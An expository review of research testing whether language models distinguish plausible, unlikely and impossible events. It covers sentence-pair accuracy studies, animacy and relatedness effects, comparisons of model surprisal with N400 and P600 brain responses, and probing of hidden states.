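Kauf and colleagues first reported results on the laptop and nanny pairs in 2022, and the 2023 version of their study covers five models: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT. MPT, the largest, has 30 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the plausible sentence the higher score. The last row gives the same percentage for the averaged human ratings.

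| | Laptop bought teacher | Boy tutored nanny | Actor won battle | Criminal arresting cop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT | 97 | 84 | 93 | 89 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 | 88 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 | 91 | 79 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 | 86 | 89 |
| People | 100 | 95 | 99 | 100 |

On the laptop pairs, the scores of MPT and RoBERTa were not significantly different from the human score, but on the nanny pairs all five models did significantly worse than people. From the laptop pairs to the nanny pairs, accuracy dropped by 5 percentage points for people and by an average of 18 for the models. Putting the sentences in the passive made little difference, so the models weren't just choosing whichever sentence began with a living thing.

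The laptop pairs are easy, however. A small network trained on only a million words ranked 80% of them correctly, and a method that uses word vectors to estimate an event's typical participants ranked 90% correctly. Both did no better than guessing on the nanny pairs. A high score on the laptop pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model knows much about events, since it may only have learned that buyers are people.

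Kauf and colleagues tested seven models that process text from left to right. Even the smallest did well on the laptop pairs, and greater size didn't help there. Accuracy on the nanny pairs rose steadily with size, but MPT was still less accurate than people.

### Whether animacy or word frequency explains the gap

The worse sentence is impossible only in the laptop pairs, but the laptop and nanny pairs also differ in other ways. Only the laptop pairs mention an inanimate object, and their words are slightly more common, with an average log frequency of 11.1 against 10.8 for the nanny pairs. Either difference could have made the laptop pairs easier.

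The pairs about actors winning awards and battles test both explanations. Like the laptop pairs, they describe a person acting on a thing, but their words are even more common (11.5) and the worse sentence is unlikely rather than impossible. The models averaged 89% on these pairs, compared with 96% on the laptop pairs. The pairs about cops and criminals have the most common words (11.9), and people rated the two versions almost as far apart as the two laptop sentences. The models averaged 85% on these pairs.

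Kauf and colleagues conclude that animacy and word frequency contribute to the models' scores but don't explain the whole gap. The cop pairs provide thin evidence because there are only 38 of them, so one pair moves a model's score by almost three points. There are more award pairs, but they replace one noun instead of swapping two, so differences between the nouns can also affect the scores.

Kauf and colleagues suggest three reasons why models reject impossible events more easily than unlikely ones. Models may easily learn from text that a verb needs a living subject, because nearly every sentence that uses the verb has one. Writers also report unusual events more often than ordinary ones, a tendency called reporting bias. A criminal arresting a cop would make the news, while few people would write about a laptop buying a teacher. Finally, a model may mix up who did what when both participants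 are alive and could fill either role. The study doesn't test these explanations against one another.

### Scores that follow the words

The models' scores depended heavily on which words a sentence contained. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the roles in a nanny sentence lowered its human rating by 0.38, and people rated the reversed laptop sentences another 0.37 below the reversed nanny sentences. The models' scores fell by an average of 0.07 at the first step and 0.13 at the second, nearly twice as much.

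Each model's scores also varied with at least three of these five properties: voice (active or passive), subject frequency, object frequency, overall word frequency and sentence length. None of the five had a reliable overall effect on the human ratings.

Rewording a sentence also changed the models' scores a good deal. Scores for different wordings of the same sentence had correlations ranging from 0.27 (BERT) to 0.56 (MPT and RoBERTa), compared with 0.90 for human ratings.

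The human ratings also help to sort the models' mistakes. On 19 of the 391 pairs in the main set, at most two of the five models were right, and 18 of these pairs were of the nanny type. In four of the 19, the average rater also disagreed with the label. In another six, people preferred the labelled sentence by 0.7 points or less on the seven-point scale, a difference too small to be sure of with about 23 raters.

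In the remaining nine pairs, people had a clearer preference and most models missed it. Raters scored "The principal scolded the child" 3.7 points above its reverse, and "The craftsman taught the trainee" 3.2 points above. Kauf and colleagues attribute some errors to rare words or odd spellings, but "trainee" is not a rare word. Across the whole set, more models tended to be right when the human preference was larger.

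### Why these pairs don't test possibility alone

In all of these pairs, the better sentence describes a typical event, such as a teacher buying a laptop. A model could therefore pass every test by recognizing typical events, even if it couldn't tell possible events from impossible ones. The lower scores on the nanny pairs show that unlikely events are harder to tell from typical ones than impossible events are, but they don't show whether a model would rate an unlikely event as more plausible than an impossible one.

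Michaelov and colleagues describe a study by Jones and colleagues (2022) that came closer to that comparison. It used the full set that includes the sentences about a sweater filled with clothes, leaves or water. BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently give the odd but workable endings a higher probability than the physically impossible ones. GPT-3 did so on average, though its probabilities did not fully account for how sensible people found the sentences.

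Jones and colleagues did not report how many pairs each model got right, so an average could hide many failures. The sentences were also written with workable and impossible endings balanced for relatedness. That is good practice in an experiment on people, but it means the test couldn't catch a model that relies on relatedness instead of possibility.

### Unlikely events against impossible ones

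Michaelov and colleagues wrote sentences to detect such a model. In one, a car was given a parking ticket by the explorer, which is possible but unlikely, and the word "explorer" has little to do with cars. Another ends with "the brake" instead, which is related to cars but makes the sentence impossible. These endings correspond to "guest" and "medication" in the cure sentence.

The study tested base models from ten families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, the largest with 14 billion parameters. According to the paper's text, there were 35 models, and each comparison used 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs. But the paper's list of English results has 40 models, and the accuracies fit 155 and 58 pairs. The table gives the average for all 40 models, along with the gap between the human ratings that Vega-Mendoza and colleagues collected for each type of ending.

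| Better ending | Worse ending | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest model | Gap in human ratings (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% | 96–100% | 5.7 |
| doctor | guest | 98% | 94–100% | 5.0 |
| doctor | medication | 93% | 86–98% | 5.4 |
| doctor | patient | 83% | 70–90% | 4.4 |
| patient | stamp | 95% | 87–99% | 1.3 |
| guest | stamp | 78% | 68–85% | 0.7 |
| patient | medication | 75% | 69–79% | 1.0 |
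| guest | medication | 32% | 17–43% | 0.4 |

The models did well when "doctor" was the better ending, as they had on the laptop pairs, but relatedness still affected their choices. They chose "doctor" over "guest" almost every time and over "patient" only 83% of the time, although people rated the "patient" ending far below the "doctor" one.

The bottom four rows compare unlikely events with impossible ones. When the two words were equally related to the context, the models chose the possible event about three times in four. This is well above chance, so their probabilities reflect something about possibility, or at least about which verbs need a living subject. Accuracy was 95% when only the possible word was related to the context and 32% when only the impossible word was, with no model above 43% in the latter case.

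These four averages fit a simple sum. Accuracy can be converted to log-odds:

log-odds = ln [accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

This is 0 for a model that guesses, positive above 50% and negative below it. With relatedness equal, as in the guest and stamp pairs, the average is about 1.2, which we can take as the value of being possible. Relatedness is worth about 1.9:

- patient against stamp: 1.2 + 1.9 = 3.1, or about 95%
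- guest against medication: 1.2 − 1.9 = −0.7, or about 33%

By this rough measure, relatedness counted for about one and a half times as much as possibility. The calculation uses averages over many models and doesn't show how any of them works.

In the Mandarin tests, the 25 models trained on Mandarin preferred a sentence in which a student solved a maths problem to one in which the student baffled it 81% of the time on average. When they had to choose between the student hanging the problem, which is unlikely, and baffling it, which is impossible, they were right 34% of the time, and the best model scored exactly 50%.

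In Mandarin, the models averaged 55% when choosing between hanging the problem and restraining it, where neither verb is on topic, and only three of the 25 scored above the range expected from guessing. The English models scored 78% on the matching comparison between "guest" and "stamp". Relatedness therefore can't be the only reason the models do badly in Mandarin. Sentences like the one about students hanging a maths problem may be too odd for the models to prefer, or some of the Mandarin pairs may be less clear than their labels suggest.

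### Word frequency, size and training

Michaelov and colleagues used a regression to check whether relatedness still mattered once they took account of other properties of the words. In outline, it predicts whether a model ranks a given pair correctly:

log-odds(correct) = b₀ + b₁R₊ + b₂R₋ + b₃T₊ + b₄T₋ + b₅F₊ + b₆F₋

R is a word's relatedness to its context, T is the typicality of the event as rated by humans, and F is the word's frequency. The plus sign marks the word that makes the event possible, and the minus sign the word that makes it impossible. The full regression also gives each model and each sentence context its own baseline, and lets the effect of each property vary across models and contexts.

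All six properties affected accuracy. Models did better when the possible word was more related, typical or common, and worse when the impossible word was more related, typical or common. The statistical results were clearest for frequency, which Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge could confound such tests. But frequency can't easily explain why accuracy on the guest and medication pairs fell below 50%. The words of those two types are almost equally common on average, so frequency should cause errors in both directions.

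Michaelov and colleagues examined whether the problem disappears in larger models. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. They tested ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the final accuracy for four of these sizes.

| Pythia model | doctor against medication | guest against stamp | guest against medication |
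|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 61% | 56% | 30% |
| 160 million | 82% | 72% | 33% |
| 1 billion | 90% | 78% | 34% |
| 6.9 billion | 93% | 75% | 28% |

Larger models did much better than smaller ones when the more plausible event was typical, but no better when an unrelated possible word was paired with a related impossible one. The same pattern appeared during training. Before training, the model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 46% on the guest and medication pairs, which is about chance. It scored 29% after about 16 billion tokens of text and 28% after nearly 300 billion. Over the same period, its accuracy on the doctor and medication pairs rose from 45% to 93%.

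Results varied among the other families. The three smallest BLOOM models did better than the two larger ones on the guest and medication pairs, and the first Gemma models scored 40% and 41% while both Gemma 2 models scored below 20%. But among the Qwen 2 models, accuracy rose slightly with size, from 34% to 36%. Michaelov and colleagues warn that training on more data might make the problem worse. The results support only the narrower conclusion that size made no consistent difference among base models with up to 14 billion parameters.

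### What people say about the pairs that models fail

Models fail most often on the pairs where people have the weakest preference. The ratings of the guest and medication types differ by only 0.4 points, and readers given just two response buttons rejected both types about equally often. Michaelov and colleagues point out that raters found the impossible sentences significantly less plausible than the possible ones, but this is a difference between averages and doesn't mean that people would choose the guest in every pair.

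Based on Vega-Mendoza and colleagues' averages and standard deviations, the guest would score higher in about 65% of comparisons if the ratings for the two types were independent and followed bell curves. The true figure could be quite different, because ratings bunch up at the bottom of the scale and often tie. The estimate still suggests that a fair human score for these pairs would be well below 100%, unlike the human score for the laptop pairs.

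A weak human preference makes the models' result less surprising but doesn't fully explain it. If the models were as unsure as the raters, they would score around 50% or slightly higher. They scored 32%, so they usually preferred the sentence that people rated slightly lower. The ratings also don't explain the order of the other results. People saw a bigger difference between "doctor" and "patient" (4.4 points) than between "patient" and "stamp" (1.3 points), but the models did better on the second comparison, presumably because "stamp" is off topic.

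Michaelov and colleagues describe their result as a failure to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. One objection is that a base model is trained to predict text, not to judge events. A sentence about a disease is more likely to mention medication than a guest, even if the writer has made a slip or is using words loosely. Both sentences are unlikely, but a good predictor might reasonably give the one about medication a higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues themselves call the use of relatedness adaptive, since words in ordinary text usually suit their topic.

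Given this objection, the models may still know that medications can't discover things. They might answer correctly if asked, but Michaelov and colleagues deliberately tested only their predictions. Sentence probability is still a poor measure of plausibility, because a score that favors the medication two times in three misleads a tester who wants to know which event could happen, whatever the model knows.

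The paper lists several other limits. All the impossible sentences are animacy violations, so the result may not hold for other kinds of impossibility. Some could have a figurative reading or be the beginning of a sensible sentence, despite the precautions both teams took. There were no plausibility ratings for the Mandarin sentences, but the paper argues that the near-identical pattern in English makes problems with them unlikely. The low score for hanging against restraining weakens that argument. The sets are small, and both languages have plenty of training text.

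### A test in which probabilities do separate the categories

The results of Hu and colleagues seem to contradict those of Michaelov and colleagues. Hu's team gave models 70 sets of sentences like the one about baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh, which people had sorted as probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable respectively. For comparison, they added a fifth, ungrammatical ending to each set, such as "baking a cake inside grasp".

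The models tested were three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each ending's score was the average surprisal of its tokens, including a final full stop. For all five models, this score rose in the expected order, from probable to improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical endings.

Rare words could have caused the differences in surprisal, so Hu and colleagues counted how often each ending occurred in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens and included the count in a regression. The increase in surprisal from each category to the next remained significant. For the largest Llama model, surprisal rose by about 1.2 per token from probable to improbable, 1.4 from improbable to impossible and 1.3 from impossible to inconceivable. Endings such as "a sigh" were more common in text than the others, which should have lowered their surprisal.

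As a further check, the researchers scored the endings with a program that only looks up how often sequences of words occur in the same collection. Its scores barely separated the ungrammatical endings from the others and did not differ reliably among the other categories. The models must therefore have learned something that generalises beyond the exact phrases in a text collection.

Hu and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo, through its training, from 2 billion tokens to 2 trillion. It separated the ungrammatical endings first and distinguished improbable from impossible events last. This matches studies showing that young children tend to call improbable events impossible. It also fits Michaelov and colleagues' finding that models have difficulty telling unlikely events from impossible ones, although OLMo eventually did so.

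### Why the results differ

Both studies tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It scored 31% on the guest and medication pairs, but its surprisal was clearly higher for Hu and colleagues' impossible endings than for their improbable ones. Both studies also used the model's probabilities, with small differences in how they handled words made up of several tokens. The discrepancy therefore probably comes mostly from differences in the sentences and in how the studies summarised the results.

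Hu and colleagues' improbable events, such as a cake in an airfryer, are much more believable than a guest who discovers a cure. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the improbable events an average likelihood of 46 and the impossible ones 5. When asked to categorize the events, people labelled the improbable ones probable 36% of the time. The gap between improbable and impossible events covers about 40% of the scale, while the gap between "guest" and "medication" covers only 7% of the range from 1 to 7. The questions and scales differ, but not by enough to explain the difference between these gaps.

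The role of relatedness also differs between the two sets. Hu and colleagues didn't make it conflict with possibility, and in several of their examples the possible option is also the more closely related one. Snow is more related to chilling a drink than fire is, and detergent is more related to washing hair than a rainbow is. A model that relied partly on relatedness would often get these examples right, but Michaelov and colleagues chose their hardest pairs so that such a model would get them wrong.

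The studies also report different quantities. Hu and colleagues mainly compare the average surprisal of whole categories, while Michaelov and colleagues count the pairs a model gets right. Suppose a model gives the impossible event 4 bits more surprisal than the other event in seven of ten pairs, and 2 bits less in the other three. The impossible event then averages 2.2 bits more surprisal, but the model still gets 30% of the pairs wrong.

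Hu and colleagues also discuss a different apparent conflict, with Kauf and colleagues' finding that models struggled to tell likely events from unlikely ones. They suggest that sentences about nannies, boys and actors require social knowledge, while sentences about cakes and ovens require physical knowledge. It is also easier to imagine a context that makes sense of an unlikely social event. An actor could "win a battle" against rivals for a part, whereas few situations would lead anyone to chill a drink with snow. This explanation is plausible, but neither study varied the type of knowledge while holding everything else constant. The conflict is also a matter of degree, because Kauf and colleagues' models still ranked most of the nanny and award pairs correctly.

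Model probabilities seem to follow large differences in plausibility well but become unreliable when the difference is small. They can be higher for the less plausible event if its words are more closely related.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Michaelov and colleagues' sentence pairs on the much more capable models released since. For open models such as Qwen 3, a tester could compare sentence probabilities in the same way. Commercial models usually have to be asked for a judgement instead. This changes the test, because the model is then told to think about plausibility, whereas a base model predicts text without that instruction.

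*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) is the recent test with the most similar research question, but it covers only possible events. Models wrote and judged sets of four sentences that differed only in who performed an action. In one example, somebody catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. All four could catch a ball, so the set contains no animacy violations.

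Eight psycholinguistics students each rated 120 of the sentences as a check on the models' judgements. The researchers then asked whether each model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. Of six models, only GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking met this standard. More reasoning generally improved agreement with people, but not enough for the other four models to meet the standard.

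The sentences near the boundary between plausible and implausible were the hardest. The best model was right on only 57% of the somewhat implausible ones. The students also disagreed most about sentences near this boundary, so part of the shortfall reflects unclear cases. The person in a somewhat implausible sentence is also meant to have something in common with the typical one, as a hockey player and a goalie are both athletes. These sentences therefore resemble the "patient" ending, since a patient, like a doctor, is connected with medicine. That was the ending the older base models most often confused with "doctor".

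Baghel and colleagues also tested whether models can write such sets, which would save researchers a lot of work. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1 produced a set that met all the requirements 17% of the time. The rate rose to 75% when it first reasoned about the whole set and then revised its work using feedback. GPT-5.1 was also the main judge of the sets, so these rates depend partly on how it grades. Qwen3-30B, an open model, matched its decisions about which sets deserved the top grade about 82% of the time. The researchers recommend that people check even the sets with the top grade.

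Plausibility can have little influence on a model when grammar is also involved. Another recent paper, *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested people and three models on ambiguous Turkish sentences. Changing which reading was more plausible shifted people's choices by 38.9 percentage points but had much less effect on the models. Both readings described possible events, so this test also leaves out impossible events.

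*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 with three or four billion parameters, predict whether a sentence should continue with a living or a lifeless thing. In each model, a group of internal components was enough to reproduce this behaviour, but those components transferred unevenly to other sets of animacy sentences. A model's good score on one set is therefore not a safe guide to its score on another.

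## Using the N400 itself as the yardstick

Pair tests compare a model with the judgements people make after reading a sentence. A tester can instead compare the model with the N400, by checking whether its surprisal at a word predicts the size of readers' N400 to the same word in the same context. A model then scores well for matching readers' first response, even when that response is misleading.

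Surprisal suits the comparison because it depends only on the probability of the word that appeared. The N400 similarly depends on how well the context prepared readers for that word, not on how strongly they expected a different one. Nearly everyone expects "month" after "The bill was due at the end of the", but as Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) explain in *Strong Prediction*, "hour" there produces an N400 about the same size as an unlikely word does in a sentence that suggests no particular ending.

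### From brain recordings to a regression

In their own study, for example, fifty people read 125 sentences, each with one of four endings. Other people from the same student pool had supplied the cloze probabilities and rated the plausibility of each sentence from 1 (very plausible) to 5 (very implausible).

| Type of ending | It's hard to admit when one is … | Mean cloze probability | Mean plausibility rating |
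|---|---|---|---|
| Best | wrong | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| Related to the best | incorrect | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Unrelated to the best | lonely | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Implausible | screened | 0% | 4.3 |

The readers saw two words a second and answered occasional questions about the topic, so they did not have to judge plausibility. For each reader and sentence, the researchers averaged the voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the last word, at nine electrodes over the middle and back of the head. They gave the same sentences to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2020, and recorded its surprisal at the last word.

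Averaging the recordings for each type of ending, as in the experiments with the five endings, would leave only four numbers, which many different scores could put in the right order. The researchers therefore kept every recording, up to 6,250 of them, and fitted a regression:

N400 = b₀ + b₁ × surprisal + b₂ × frequency + b₃ × neighbours + baselines + noise

"Neighbours" is the number of words that differ from the last word by one letter. Each reader, sentence, last word and electrode has its own baseline. If higher surprisal predicts a larger N400, b₁ should be negative, because a larger N400 is a more negative voltage.

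To compare predictors, the researchers put each one into the regression in place of surprisal and calculated Akaike's information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the regression estimates and L is the probability of the data under the fitted regression. A lower AIC is better, and the researchers treated a difference of 4 as substantial. The table, calculated from the study's test statistics, shows how much each predictor lowers the AIC when added to a regression that has only the controls.

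| Predictor | Drop in AIC |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the context (GloVe word vectors) | 28.6 |
| Cloze probability | 29.6 |
| Similarity to the context (fastText word vectors) | 47.1 |
| Plausibility rating | 112.5 |
| GPT-3 surprisal | 124.6 |
| Type of ending, as a four-way label | 127.6 |

Surprisal predicted the N400 better than any other single measure and about as well as the experimenters' own labels.

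A separate check concerns the experimental contrasts. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* that a model's surprisal can differ between two conditions without accounting for the difference in people. They recommend comparing two regressions:

- full: human response ~ condition + surprisal
- reduced: human response ~ surprisal

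If the full regression fits no better, surprisal accounts for the whole effect of the condition. If it fits better, people respond to something that surprisal doesn't capture, even if surprisal changes in the right direction.

GPT-3 did well on this kind of check. Adding plausibility ratings to the regression with surprisal did not improve it (p = 0.72), and neither did adding similarity to the context. The one doubtful case was "incorrect", which had almost as small an N400 as "wrong" even though people supplied "wrong" far more often. GPT-3's surprisal for "incorrect" was too high for such a small N400. Adding each word's similarity to the best ending improved the regression slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.19).

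The earlier *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) found that surprisal predicts the N400 better than cloze probability does, presumably because surprisal can still rank words that no participant gives in a cloze task.

### What recurrent networks matched and missed in 2020

The contrasts that matter most for animacy come from older work with much weaker models. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) tested which published N400 effects also appear in surprisal. They ran the sentences from eleven experiments through two recurrent neural networks, an older kind of model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. One was trained on 90 million tokens of text and the other on a billion. The table compares the human and model results for some of the contrasts. In each row, the critical word is the last one shown.

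| Critical sentence | Compared with | N400 | Surprisal in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors accuse sheriffs | … defendants | larger | higher |
| The boat sailed down the river and coughed | … sank | larger | higher |
| The chef entrusted the recipe to carrots | … relatives | larger | higher |
| The unpleasant cough syrup was witnessing | The murder had been witnessed | larger | higher |
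| The murder had been witnessing | The murder had been witnessed | not larger | higher |
| The aunt heard that he | … she | not larger | higher |
| Few prosecutors accuse defendants | Most prosecutors … | larger | no reliable difference |

The networks matched the N400 on two plain animacy violations, a boat that coughs and a recipe entrusted to carrots. They failed to match it on another, a murder that witnesses something, because "witnessing" was surprising to the networks but barely increased readers' N400s. The sentence about eggs that would eat showed the same pattern. The networks did partly match people, since "witnessing" was less surprising to the networks after the murder than after the cough syrup.

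For the murder sentence, the networks gave the verb a lower probability in the impossible version, which is a success in a test based on labels but an error when measured against the N400. Michaelov and Bergen suggested making the networks' predictions more like people's by weighting each possible next word by its similarity to the rest of the sentence. This would also make the networks worse at rejecting impossible events.

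This study checked only whether differences were significant and in the same direction, not whether they were the right size. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures*, a 2024 study of sentences about who did what to whom, found a similar limit. Surprisal predicted people's brain responses only when the researchers added a preference for interpreting a noun as the one performing the action.

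### Impossible words that suit the topic

Models and people can also err in the same direction. Metusalem and colleagues used 72 scenarios, including the art museum story in which "painting" produced a smaller N400 than the equally senseless "toothbrush". In another, reproduced in *A Model of Online Temporal-Spatial Integration for Immediacy and Overrule*, a woman sees a car run a red light and then hears a terrible "crash", "policeman" or "conductor", depending on the version. According to *Integration of World Knowledge and Temporary Information*, the N400 reduction disappeared in a second experiment that left out the context, so it came from the event in the story, not from the words themselves.

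*Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2022) tested eight transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on these scenarios. It also used sentences from two other experiments, in which the related word is linked to the expected word rather than to the wider event. For example, a commuter drives to work in her "car" (expected), "brakes" (related) or "poetry" (unrelated). The related word had reliably lower surprisal than the unrelated word in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment. The exception was BERT on the commuter sentences, where the two had practically the same surprisal.

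Researchers have long disputed why people show a smaller N400 to "painting". Many had argued that it requires a separate process that activates associated words, because an efficient predictor would have no reason to prepare for a word that makes no sense. The models are trained only to predict words and show the same preference, so prediction alone is enough to produce it. Michaelov and Bergen add that this does not prove the brain works that way. They also thought the result pointed to a limit of language modelling, because comprehension involves much more than the kind of prediction the N400 reflects.

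The museum scenarios show that low surprisal for an impossible word can be humanlike, but a model's preference for an impossible word isn't always so. Base models favour the medication over the guest as the discoverer of a cure, and neither readers' N400s nor their ratings showed that preference.

### Does a match explain anything?

Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surprisal is Not a Theory* that researchers now search for the best-fitting model instead of an explanation. Many take surprisal from dozens of language models and treat the models as interchangeable, although each may base its probabilities on different information.

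The researchers compared three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with cloze probabilities for 3,085 sentences. The final-layer probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. The researchers also looked at the prediction each model would make if it stopped at an earlier layer. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply at the last layer, while in Pythia they rose gradually. Two models can therefore fit human data about equally well even though their predictions develop differently across layers.

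The usual reply is that surprisal theory was never about the route. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes it as a claim about what human sentence processing achieves, neutral about how the brain does it. Roger Levy gave the mathematical reason in 2008. Suppose a reader is considering four complete interpretations of an unfinished sentence, all equally likely, and the next word fits only one of them. The probability of that word was 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The reader's belief in the surviving interpretation rises from 1/4 to 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones is log₂(1 ÷ ¼), also 2 bits. The two quantities are equal whatever kind of structure the interpretations are, provided that each one settles which words the sentence contains:

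D(beliefs after the word ‖ beliefs before it) = −log₂ P(word | context)

This reply defends the claim that effort follows predictability. It does not support the further claim that a model whose surprisal fits the data well processes sentences as people do, so the criticism of that claim stands.

A more important result for animacy is that the models in the same experiment agreed less well with people on words that few people offered than on words that many did. Some of the gap may come from the human data, because a handful of answers gives a poor estimate of a small probability. But few people, if any, offer impossible words, so a good fit over a whole set of sentences can come mostly from the ordinary words.

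### One number for two brain responses

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* that no single number per word can match both the N400 and the P600. In one of their example stories, John enters a restaurant and before long opens the menu. In the other, he leaves the restaurant and before long opens the menu. "Menu" is unexpected after he leaves, but it is equally associated with restaurants in both stories. The N400 to "menu" is the same in both, while the P600 is larger when he has left. Surprisal would therefore have to be equal across the stories to match the N400 but differ to match the P600.

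Krieger and colleagues tested language models on three German experiments of this kind and found that surprisal did not consistently match either the N400 or the P600. Association with the context lowered surprisal, especially in smaller models, but surprisal still differed between conditions where people's N400s did not. It was therefore too high to match the N400, and its dependence on association kept it from matching the P600. They suggest that the P600 may be the better human counterpart to surprisal, because it varies with expectation but is not affected by association.

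In a conference paper a year earlier that is more relevant to animacy, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal did account for the P600 when a word broke a selectional restriction. Surprisal did not account for the P600 for subtler violations of what people know about everyday events, like the menu opened too late, or for degrees of implausibility. A model might therefore match the P600 for animacy violations without the event knowledge that produces a P600 elsewhere.

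Other results are mixed. In one set of recordings from ordinary reading, surprisal from GPT models predicted the P600, whereas earlier types of model had failed to. In *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025), surprisal from a model that processes speech predicted listeners' responses between 300 and 600 milliseconds but not between 600 and 1,000.

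One reply is to divide surprisal into parts. *Decomposition of surprisal* links a shallow part to the N400 and the remainder to the P600. Another reply is to build a model with more than one output. The network in *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* has one layer that retrieves word meanings and another that integrates them. The researchers estimated the N400 and the P600 from the amount of change in the first and second layers respectively, and estimated surprisal separately. Both replies imply that plain surprisal from a language model is not enough.

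### Better models and worse fits

If surprisal measures human effort, models that predict text better should also predict human responses better. This has mostly held for the N400. *The more human-like the language model* compared 43 transformers and found that GPT-J and OPT-6.7B, with six and nearly seven billion parameters, predicted the N400 best.

For reading times, by contrast, *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) cites several studies in which larger models and models trained on more text made worse predictions. Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer an explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They used eye movements from 470 people reading 55 passages and found that reading time correlated most strongly with simple statistics, mainly how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Surprisal from the Pythia models fitted reading times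 best early in training, when the models' predictions were most like those statistics.

They trace this to timing. Readers usually move their eyes off a word within 250 milliseconds of landing on it, and they have to plan that movement earlier. When they plan it, the N400 to the previous word may still be under way, so they often move on before they have worked out what the sentence means so far. A model that uses the whole context well therefore has information that readers often don't yet have when they move their eyes.

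The N400 has the same kind of problem in sentences designed so that a word is related to the context but makes little sense in it. An ideal predictor would find "menu" surprising after John has left the restaurant, and a better language model should come closer to that ideal. It would then fit the N400 worse on these sentences, while perhaps fitting it better on ordinary text, where related words are nearly always the likely ones. Lee and colleagues' finding that larger models resemble early brain responses less on role reversals is consistent with this. A better fit to the N400 is therefore ambiguous unless the tester reports which sentences produced it.

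### What a good match supports

A good match suggests that a model's expectations for the next word rise and fall with whatever makes a word easy or hard for readers in the first half second. Even this claim is weaker for very unlikely words. In *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, the best predictor for most combinations of model and dataset was surprisal raised to the power 0.6, which compresses differences at the top of the scale. With the invented surprisals used earlier for the cure sentence (2 bits for "doctor", 10 for "medication" and 12 for "guest"), the step from "doctor" to "medication" becomes 2.5 and the step from "medication" to "guest" only 0.5. The N400 is therefore least informative at the high surprisals where unlikely words have to be told apart from impossible ones.

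The match also doesn't test the model's judgement of what is possible. GPT-3's surprisal accounted for the whole effect of plausibility on the N400, but those sentences had three types of plausible ending and one implausible type, with no separate group for events that could happen but seldom do. The sentences about filling a sweater with leaves or water do separate odd events from impossible ones. For these, Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in how sensible people found the sentences, while the difference between workable and unworkable objects explained about a third.

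A test that uses the N400 as its standard should therefore include sentences where the N400 differs from considered judgement, such as those about the murder that witnesses and the menu opened too late, and report the results for them separately. If "menu" is no more surprising to a model after John has left, the model has matched the readers' N400. Whether its judgements reflect that he can no longer order should be tested by asking it directly, with the ratings as the standard.

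## Looking for the distinction inside the model

A model may hold information that shows up in neither its surprisal nor its stated answers. It turns each token into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer as the model takes in more of the context. The four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 34 layers and uses 2,560 numbers for each token. Only the last layer's state is used to compute probabilities for the next word, but anyone who can download a model can also read the states from earlier layers.

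These states could encode that an event is impossible without lowering the word's probability. That probability also depends on relatedness and word frequency, so "medication" can score higher than "guest" even if the hidden state contains evidence against it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues point out that an ungrammatical string also gains probability from the well-formed sentences it could be a mistaken version of, and the same may be true of a senseless one. A model that reads from left to right gives "medication" its probability before it has read the word, whereas the hidden state at the full stop and a person's rating both come after the whole sentence.

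### Classifiers for the laptop and nanny sentences

In 2023, Kauf and colleagues looked for plausibility in the hidden states of their five models with probes, which are small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and give a label as output. For each layer they trained a logistic regression:

P(plausible) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Multiplying the matching numbers in w and h and adding the results gives w·h, which measures how far the state lies in the direction w. The function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

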